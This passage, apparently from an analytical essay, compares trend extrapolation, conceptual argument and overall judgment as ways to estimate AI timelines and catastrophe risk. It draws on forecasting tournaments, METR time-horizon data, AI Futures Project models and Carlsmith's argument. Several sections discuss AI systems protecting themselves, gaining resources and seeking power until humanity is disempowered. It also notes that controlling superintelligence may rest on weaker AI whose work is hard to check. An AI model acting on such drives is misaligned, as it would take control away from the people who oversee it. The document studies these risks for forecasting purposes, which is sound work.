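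The method assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will do well on the real ones. Some evidence supports this when the two are similar. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) examines two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament and describes growing evidence that forecasters who have done well tend to keep doing well. It is harder to establish whether skill at forecasting next year's news carries over to forecasting an AI catastrophe.

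The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has produced the most direct evidence so far. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity, answered 172 questions, and the answers to 38 were known by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as they did in July 2025.

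| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of these four results alone favours the domain experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between two and four to one. If the results were independent, together they would favour it by about 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all four, so together they probably favour the experts' view only somewhat more strongly than one result alone does.

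The participants expected too much of green technology, so they didn't underestimate technology across the board. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable power would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. To correct for bias, a forecaster would need to know which topic the bias applied to.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave the median a weak lead over the no-change method, but it didn't beat the trend method.

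This counts in favour of trend extrapolation, but less than it might seem. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the simple methods' success partly to the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. T is about a large change many years ahead, where the case for trend extrapolation is weakest.

The tournament doesn't help us judge forecasts of catastrophe. Participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-run risk, so the best short-run forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. One reason may be that worried and unworried participants gave similar answers to the short-run questions. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) reports that experts and superforecasters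 agreed on many of these questions but disagreed sharply about the risks the questions were meant to predict. If worried and unworried forecasters both give an event a 60% chance, its outcome can't show which group is more reliable.

The tournament also scores participants rather than processes, and a participant may have used a trend for one question and a hunch for the next. To learn which process is better, participants would have to answer every question once by each process and record the answers separately. The forecaster could start doing this alone with questions about next year's AI systems. The results still wouldn't show how well an argument predicts the behaviour of much more capable AI.

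The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris propose testing skilled forecasters on very unlikely events in simulated worlds, where researchers can determine the true answers. They suspect people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but exaggerate them when asked about them. A simulated world could show how large that error is, but it could test a conceptual argument about AI only if its designers had already decided how AI behaves.

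Another possible substitute is how well someone predicts other people's opinions. The tournament's participants predicted one another's forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. That would favour the 0.05 if people who understand others' views better also tend to understand the risk better. But people can also score well by knowing what is commonly believed, so someone who thinks the common view is wrong has no reason to accept the score as a measure of accuracy. The institute treats it as an indicator that still needs testing, and answers to more of the tournament's questions are due in 2030.

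### Features of the task

The psychologist James Shanteau compared fields where experts judge well, such as weather forecasting, with fields where they judge badly, such as stockbroking. He concluded that the task matters more than the expert. Experts judge well when a task repeats, when they get feedback, and when they can break the problem into parts and analyse it objectively. They do worse when the task is unique, when they have to predict behaviour rather than things, and when they disagree about what they are looking at.

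Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, used this list to judge forecasts about AI. They found only one feature clearly in favour of predictions of when AI will arrive, namely that people expect such predictions to contain errors. Here is one way to apply some of Shanteau's features to the forecaster's three processes:

| Feature of tasks that experts do well | Timeline from a trend | Catastrophe from an argument | Overall judgment of catastrophe |
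|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Some, as new data arrive | None on the conclusion | None |
| Repetition | Some | None | None |
| Concerns things, not behaviour | Mostly | No | No |
| Broken into parts | Partly | Yes | No |
| Objective analysis | Partly | Little | None |

On this reading, overall judgment ranks last, slightly below conceptual argument. The difference depends mostly on whether breaking the problem into parts helps when nobody can check the parts. Shanteau's list can't show whether it does, because the list comes from tasks where researchers could compare judgments with outcomes.

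Past predictions about AI timelines fit the assessment based on the list. Armstrong and colleagues analysed 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Leaving out dates after 2100, the predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years (26 for experts and 27 for non-experts) and showed no sign of converging. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern.

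The spread of the predicted dates sets a minimum for their typical error, even though nobody knew the right date, because any bias the forecasters shared can only add to the error. The typical error was therefore at least 26 years, unless some of the disagreement came from different definitions of AI. Most of the dates rested on expert judgment, and even a forecaster who started from a trend in computing had to judge how much computing AI would need.

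Armstrong and colleagues trust a person's model more than their judgment when the two can be told apart. Their main example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 used trends in computing to make predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers assessed 172 of the predictions, allowing two extra years for them to come true. They rated 42% as true or weakly true, which was impressive for forecasts that were often quite specific, and 46% as false or weakly false. They couldn't classify the rest. Kurzweil's own reviews, which used different counts of the predictions, gave scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The trends had worked fairly well, but his assessment of his own record was unreliable. Forecasters should therefore be wary of ranking processes by remembering how well each has done.

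Armstrong and colleagues also suggest testing a trend whose outcome nobody can yet see by asking whether it would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They think Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would have held under most changes that left technological civilisation intact. A pattern in the timing of the agricultural and industrial revolutions would not have, since a different climate or less coal in Europe could have moved either revolution by centuries. The test depends on people's beliefs about history, but they can discuss these without first agreeing about AI.

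For conceptual arguments, the corresponding test is to look for hidden assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues apply it to Stephen Omohundro's argument that AI systems with almost any goal will try to protect themselves and gain resources. They think Omohundro gives strong evidence that AI could develop such drives, but that further assumptions are needed to show it very probably would. One is that AI would differ from the many people who don't seek power or try to become more rational. Critics had proposed easy ways to remove the danger, and defenders had found flaws in each one. Armstrong and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust quick rebuttals, though not as proof of the argument. The forecaster therefore has reason to consider the danger credible, but no support for a credence of 0.25 over, say, 0.10.

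The same study shows why ranking forecasters by how reliable they look can mislead. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College, where ten researchers would spend two months working on machines that use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. The four expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. All of them had done relevant theoretical or practical work, some had built working machines, and their plan divided the problem into sensible parts, but the tasks turned out to be vastly harder than they thought.

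Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published an attack on AI research that compared it to alchemy. He had no background in the field and relied largely on philosophical argument. He predicted that the optimism of the time would fade and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and context, and he was right for decades. He went too far in suggesting that digital computers were close to their limits. Still, Armstrong and colleagues conclude that anyone using reasonable criteria at the time would have mistakenly trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus.

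One reversal doesn't make the criteria worthless. Even signs that picked the better forecaster four times out of five would sometimes fail, and this case became famous partly because it was surprising. Armstrong and colleagues recommend their tools but call the results "only weak evidence". The example is particularly awkward for a forecaster who wants to rank conceptual argument last simply because it is conceptual, since here an outsider's argument did better than the judgment of people who knew the technology.

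### Disagreement among three processes

The builders of the most accurate clocks have no better clock to check them against, so they can only compare the clocks with one another. Three clocks are enough to estimate how unsteady each one is, using a method engineers call the three-cornered hat.

Suppose the forecaster predicts the years in which AI will reach a long list of milestones, and does so three times, by trend extrapolation (X), conceptual argument (Y) and overall judgment (Z). Each prediction is the correct year plus an error. Subtracting one prediction from another removes the correct year:

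X − Y = error of X − error of Y

Let a, b and c be the error variances of X, Y and Z. If the errors are independent, the variance of a difference is the sum of the two error variances:

variance of (X − Y) = a + b
variance of (X − Z) = a + c
variance of (Y − Z) = b + c

Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third leaves 2 × a, so

a = [variance of (X − Y) + variance of (X − Z) − variance of (Y − Z)] ÷ 2

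and b and c follow in the same way. If the three variances are 5, 10 and 13, then

a = (5 + 10 − 13) ÷ 2 = 1
b = (5 + 13 − 10) ÷ 2 = 4
c = (10 + 13 − 5) ÷ 2 = 9

The typical errors are the square roots: one year for trend extrapolation, two for conceptual argument and three for overall judgment. The forecaster can calculate them before any milestone is reached.

Comparing two processes, X and Y, doesn't show which is less reliable. If the difference between them has a variance of 5, their error variances could be 1 and 4, 4 and 1, or 2.5 each. A third process helps distinguish these cases because the less reliable of the two will usually lie further from it.

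The method cannot detect bias that all three processes share. If they all put every milestone ten years too late, the differences between them stay the same. Shared errors that vary from question to question are worse, because they distort the ranking. Suppose all three processes have an error variance of 4, but conceptual argument and overall judgment draw on many of the same considerations, so their errors have a covariance of 3. The variance of Y − Z is then 4 + 4 − 2 × 3 = 2, while the other two variances are 8. The formula gives error variances of 7 for trend extrapolation and 1 for each of the others. Trend extrapolation looks much less reliable than the other two because its errors are uncorrelated with theirs, although all three are equally reliable.

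A covariance between two processes' errors lowers the estimated error variance of each by that covariance and raises the third's by the same amount. The forecaster's argument and overall judgment probably share errors, so the method is likely to make both look more reliable than they are.

It also needs many questions. If the true error variances are 1, 4 and 9 and the errors are normally distributed, the estimated difference between the two least reliable processes reaches two standard deviations only after about 40 milestones, and the difference between the two most reliable ones after about 100. The forecaster's original conflict involves three credences in different statements and a single gap, so it provides only one number for estimating three variances. A ranking based on milestones would also not show which process is more reliable on P(D given T), unless a process that is good at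 predicting when AI will gain an ability is also good at predicting what AI will do.

### Which substitutes both sides could accept

People who believe the 0.25 and people who believe the 0.05 could both accept most of these substitutes, but only under conditions they had agreed on in advance.

| Substitute | Acceptable to both sides? |
|---|---|
| The forecaster's own error ranges | No, if the forecaster sets them after seeing the conflict |
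| Repeated and reworded questions | Yes, if every process takes the same test |
| Coherence | Yes between people who use the same process, but not between a calculation and a hunch |
| Nearby questions | Yes, if both sides choose them before learning the answers |
| Predicting other people's opinions | No, since it favours whoever agrees with the majority |
| Features of the task | Yes, but only as weak evidence |
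| Three-cornered hat | Yes, if both sides believe that the errors are independent |

The format experiment shows how much the conditions matter. The public's direct estimates of extinction proved very unstable, and someone who believes the 0.25 may cite this against overall judgment. Someone who believes the 0.05 could accept the finding but reasonably ask for the same test of the argument, with the probability of each premise given once as a percentage and once as odds. If those probabilities moved as much as the public's estimates did, the experiment would be no reason to rank overall judgment below conceptual argument.

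## How reliable timelines extrapolated from compute and benchmark trends are

The forecaster got P(T) = 0.80 by extending a trend. This process has a fair record on short-run questions. In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat a method that simply extended the current trend. But going from a rising benchmark score to a probability that AI will outperform experts at nearly all cognitive work by 2040 takes five steps, and four of them depend mostly on judgment.

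| Step | Example | Mostly data or judgment? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a measure | The length of software task that AI can complete | Judgment |
| Fit a curve | That length doubles every four months | Data, once someone has chosen which years to include |
| Extend the curve | The doublings continue at the same pace until 2030 | Judgment |
| Choose the level that counts | AI that can complete year-long tasks can replace software engineers | Judgment |
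| Turn the date into a probability | 60% by 2030 and 80% by 2035 | Judgment |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has since revised its forecasting models several times. It publishes the models' parameters and its reasons for changing them, so outsiders can see how much each step contributes to the result.

### Fitting and extending the curve

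Many of these forecasts start from the time horizon, a measure created by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. METR gives AI models tasks that people have also completed, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. Its 80% horizon is shorter, because models are more reliable on shorter tasks.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on the years measured. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Over three years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 280 if it doubled every 135 days, and about 37 if it doubled every 210 days.

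Once someone has chosen which years to fit, the data determine the growth rate fairly well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of four months, the curve would then reach any given level about five months earlier or later.

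A steady doubling time doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

The shape of the curve matters more than any of this. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. Each later one could take the same time, or 10% less or more than the one before it:

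| Each doubling takes | Time for 3 doublings | Time for 15 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 10.8 months | 32 months |
| The same time | 12 months | 60 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 13.2 months | 127 months |

The curves are less than three months apart after three doublings, a gap that could easily be lost in noisy data, but nearly eight years apart after fifteen.

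In the AI Futures Project's model, a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor controls this shape. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, changing this parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2049.

The argument that doublings will get faster is partly conceptual. If AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some point, and an exponential curve never becomes infinite in finite time. In a discussion of the model hosted by the AI Futures Project, a reader replied that an AI with an 80% horizon of ten years would already be superhuman, so its horizon need not become infinite. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, called that view reasonable and said users could set the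 model to match it. A timeline that appears to come from a trend can thus depend on the definition of "superhuman".

In 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, had made a broader criticism of the original *AI 2027* model. Titotal showed that two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable parameters, could both fit the past data closely, yet one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Titotal also objected that every simulation set the current horizon at exactly 15 minutes, even though METR had published error bars for it.

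Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, defends such models in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* by arguing that people can't avoid making decisions that depend on timelines. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, is betting on how long human lawyers will be useful. This is a good reason to have a timeline and to make it explicit, but it doesn't answer the point about the curves, because having to make a decision is not evidence about which curve is right.

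### Choosing the level that counts

The AI Futures Project's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the December 2025 version of the project's model, the predicted date for this milestone depended on the time horizon that such an AI would need. Kokotajlo's median estimate of that horizon was three years, while Lifland's was 125 years.

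The second figure is about 42 times the first, or 5.4 doublings. Both forecasters then used a doubling time of 5.5 months, so the gap amounts to two and a half years. Their median dates for the Automated Coder, late 2029 and early 2032, were a little over two years apart. The comparison is rough because their model allows doublings to speed up. Still, two people looking at the same benchmark data could disagree by about that much simply because they differed on what the data would have to show.

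Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, named this as a huge weakness of the method, and added that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough. From August 2026 they gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They assumed that the uplift minus 1, which is the extra speed, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19:

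log₂(19 ÷ 1) × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the value in the full model, delays it by less than four months, so the choice of target level matters much less than it did with time horizons.

The current uplift, however, is harder to measure. Kokotajlo's lower bound, 1.04, came from a METR study whose results METR thought were biased downward. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the Automated Coder by nearly two years. The doubling time came partly from surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, of 4. Taken literally, these answers imply the extra speed doubled every two months, but the first figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo settled on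 five months partly because colleagues thought growth was slower than the surveys suggested. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and found that a survey of this sort provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. It uses well-measured data, but someone still has to guess how much revenue a company with an Automated Coder would have. Revenue also depends on other things, such as how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

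The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the parameters for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that a wish to confirm existing views may have influenced the choices. The forecasters tried not to look at the results before choosing parameters, although Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting the uplift parameters.

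Kwa's simpler model predicts the fraction f of AI research tasks that AI can automate, without using time horizons. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. If people have to do the remaining tasks and automated tasks take almost no time, research labour speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f), which is 2 when AI automates half the tasks and 100 when it automates 99%. The fraction rises along an S-shaped curve with effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

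The steepness of this curve is again a guess. Kwa assumes that the natural logarithm of effective compute must rise by between 1.5 and 4.2 to go from 50% to 73% automation. Going from 50% to 99% takes 4.6 times that rise, so effective compute must grow about a thousandfold at the low end of the range and about 240-million-fold at the high end. At the model's starting growth rate of about 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 or 7.5 years. Kwa calls the parameter values "basically educated guesses" and doesn't put much weight on the exact date.

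### From late 2029 to 2027

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved earlier three times in the eleven months after December 2025.

| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% before 2029 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

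The Superhuman AI Researcher is a more demanding milestone, reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasts moved earlier even though the milestone became harder.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives several reasons for the April change. New models had continued the fast trend, and the forecasters cut their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months at a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half, so between a third and a half of the shift may have come from his new opinion about the required horizon.

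The November change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal version of a broad capability index were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The published evidence is less precise than the headline, since other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of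 the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

It is also unclear whether progress jumped once or is now permanently faster. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, redraws METR's chart with different trend lines. The data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump brings every later milestone forward by the same amount, while faster growth brings more distant milestones forward by more.

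Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the date moved later. Because both results depend on a small, unusual subset of simulations from a model that had just made a bad prediction, Lifland and colleagues compared them with simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

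### Short extensions with known outcomes

Nobody has properly back-tested these models, which would mean fitting them to the data available at an earlier date and comparing their predictions with what happened next. Kwa thinks this is probably not feasible for models of automated AI research, because AI did very little of that research before 2025. But people can check the simpler claim that a benchmark trend will continue.

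Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Globaia explains that the scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores matter, and that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch refits the index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. A forecaster who extrapolated from those older models would have expected less than half the actual pace.

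Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, more than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. At 14 points a year, that trend reaches about 167 by then if it starts from the score of OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, and about 169 if it starts from o3 in April 2025, so Fable 5.2 arrived four to six months early. That error is modest over two years, but Epoch fitted the slope to data from much of the same period. A stricter test extends the AI Futures Project's August figures, a score of 161 and growth of 15 points a year, by three months. This predicts about 165 in November, which is too low by more than seven months of progress. Such short tests are noisy because scores jump when companies release new models.

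Forecasts of the time horizon have missed in both directions. Greenblatt had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought the 50% horizon to eight hours by August. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical trend, but there was no very large jump. In January 2026, when the horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the prediction was much too low.

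Cotra may have been right to revise her forecast, but the measurement alone was weak evidence for doing so. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of about 6.5 hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, which is within that model's 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could solve nearly all of METR's hardest tasks, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish a normal improvement from an enormous one.

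The fullest check on a published forecast is Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the quantities they could measure were progressing at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. The average hides large differences:

- **Software benchmark.** On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
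- **Time horizon.** The 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had originally published, which contained an error.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- **Uplift.** The effect of AI on software research was behind schedule, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of where it started.

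The forecasters graded their own scenario, which included a lot of judgment as well as trends, but they had made specific predictions in advance and published the misses. Together, these checks suggest that someone who extends a well-measured trend by a year or two will usually get the direction right and the timing wrong by a few months, with occasional much larger misses.

### From benchmarks to work

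There is much less evidence for the claim that a given benchmark level corresponds to a given ability in the world. The early evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used index scores to estimate an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate from work inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Critics replied that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that impossible tasks may distort the internal figures.

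If Naam's comparison is right and real-work horizons also double every four months, a factor of 133 delays any milestone by about 28 months. Naam argues that real-work horizons are growing much more slowly than that, in which case the delay would keep getting longer.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also describes a test in which six models were given tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index. METR extended its tasks in November because capabilities relevant to AI R&D are "getting harder to measure", in the words of the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, AI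 models designed evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI intensively on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as coding and mathematics, but not so easily on choosing a research direction.

These results show that the mapping's errors can be large and that a better fit to the benchmark data would not reduce them. They don't show that the mapping will fail, since a model that falls short of an employee this year may not next year. Nobody has yet seen an Automated Coder, let alone AI that satisfies T, so nobody has checked a predicted threshold against the real one. The predicted dates for human-level AI in the 2014 study of AI predictions were typically wrong by at least 26 years.

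The forecaster needs only P(T) by 2040, which is less sensitive to the exact slope of the trend than a predicted date is. Moving the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2032 changes that probability little, because 2032 is still eight years before the deadline. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The forecaster's 0.80 therefore depends largely on how likely those exceptions are. A 10% chance of a lasting stall and an independent 10% chance of a lasting deliberate slowdown would give 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

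A curve fitted to years of uninterrupted growth contains almost no information about either exception. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes deliberate slowdowns. Anyone who uses one of these forecasts as P(T) has to account for slowdowns separately. The forecasters adjust for other unknowns by judgment. Brendan Halstead, for example, cut the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The illustrative error of 0.1 in the logarithm of P(T), under which 0.72 and 0.88 are typical misses, is probably too small for a credence built this way.

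### Frequent revision

According to 80,000 Hours, many people in early 2025 expected advanced AI soon, grew sceptical later that year and expected it soon again in 2026. When the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave dates several years later than the scenario's, one reader wrote that they had lost some trust in the project's forecasting. The reader might feel the same about the reversal since then. But a forecaster who never changed a date despite so much news would be ignoring evidence.

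A surprise can justify a large revision. Suppose someone was 90% sure of a model that gave a 4% chance to the acceleration METR later estimated, and put the other 10% on a view that gave it a 40% chance. If they accept METR's estimate, their confidence in the model should fall to 0.036 ÷ (0.036 + 0.040), or 47%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a major update on METR's report is probably wise, but that such an update shows the earlier estimate was mistaken.

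Probability theory gives a way to tell responsiveness from instability, provided the forecaster records credences in one fixed statement over time. If the credences respond properly to evidence, the forecaster can't predict which way the next revision will go, because the current credence should already include any expected change. The squared changes should therefore add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty, measured as p × (1 − p) for a credence p.

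When a credence moves from 0.5 to 0.8, the squared change is 0.09, and the uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If the credence then returns to 0.5, the squared changes total 0.18, but the uncertainty is back at 0.25. One such reversal can happen by chance. If a forecaster's squared changes across many questions add up to much more than the fall in uncertainty, the forecaster is overreacting to news.

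The AI Futures Project's published medians can't be tested this way because the milestone changed between updates, and three moves towards earlier dates are too few to establish a predictable direction. The forecasters could make future revisions easier to judge by fixing the milestone and stating in advance how far each possible measurement would move them. They could also report separately how much of each change came from new data on the curve and how much from a new view of the level the curve has to reach. A revision of the second kind, like Kokotajlo's cut from three years to one, may be correct even though no measurement required it.

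The November forecasts can be tested early, unless a deliberate slowdown voids them. Suppose one person gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and another gives it 10%. Its arrival by then would favour the first forecast by 6 to 1, and its absence would favour the second by 0.9 to 0.4, or a little over 2 to 1. Either result would be among the first evidence on how well trend curves predict when a transformative ability will arrive.

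## How reliable catastrophe probabilities derived from conceptual argument are

The forecaster had no trend to extend for P(D given T), so the 0.25 came from conceptual argument. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is one of the most detailed arguments of this kind. Carlsmith gave a probability for every step, so readers can see how he reached his total and where it might be wrong.

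### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it understands the world well enough to see what it could gain from having power over people. All six premises cover the period up to 2070, and each assumes the ones before it are true.

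| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.208 |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.135 |
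| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 0.95 | 0.051 |

Carlsmith's total was therefore about 5%. He gave premise 3 less than even odds because he thought training might remove most unintended power-seeking and ordinary testing would reveal many of the remaining problems. For premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so the world could suffer that much damage and still recover control.

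The first premise is a timeline. Someone who raised it from 0.65 to 0.90 after looking at benchmark trends would get a total of 7.1%, without having learned anything about how dangerous the systems are. The other five premises give the risk once the systems are possible:

0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.079

This figure is Carlsmith's nearest equivalent to P(D given T), and it is about a third of the forecaster's 0.25. It still depends partly on timing, because a late arrival leaves little time for premises 4 and 5 to come true by 2070.

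In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note putting his total above 10%, but left the six credences unchanged. A faster timeline can't fully explain the change, since even certainty about premise 1 would raise the product only to 7.9%. He must also have become more worried about the other premises or about risks outside the argument. In late 2025 he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that AI had a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future, but gave no date. Working through the most promising plan for controlling superintelligence had made him more pessimistic. The plan required either luck or help from weaker AI systems, whose work people would find increasingly hard to check.

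### How the product can go wrong

The product leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways. Developers might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, for example, or systems that don't meet the APS definition might seek power. Carlsmith therefore treated his figure as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two. The forecaster would need to add more, because D also covers AI that causes catastrophic harm without seeking power.

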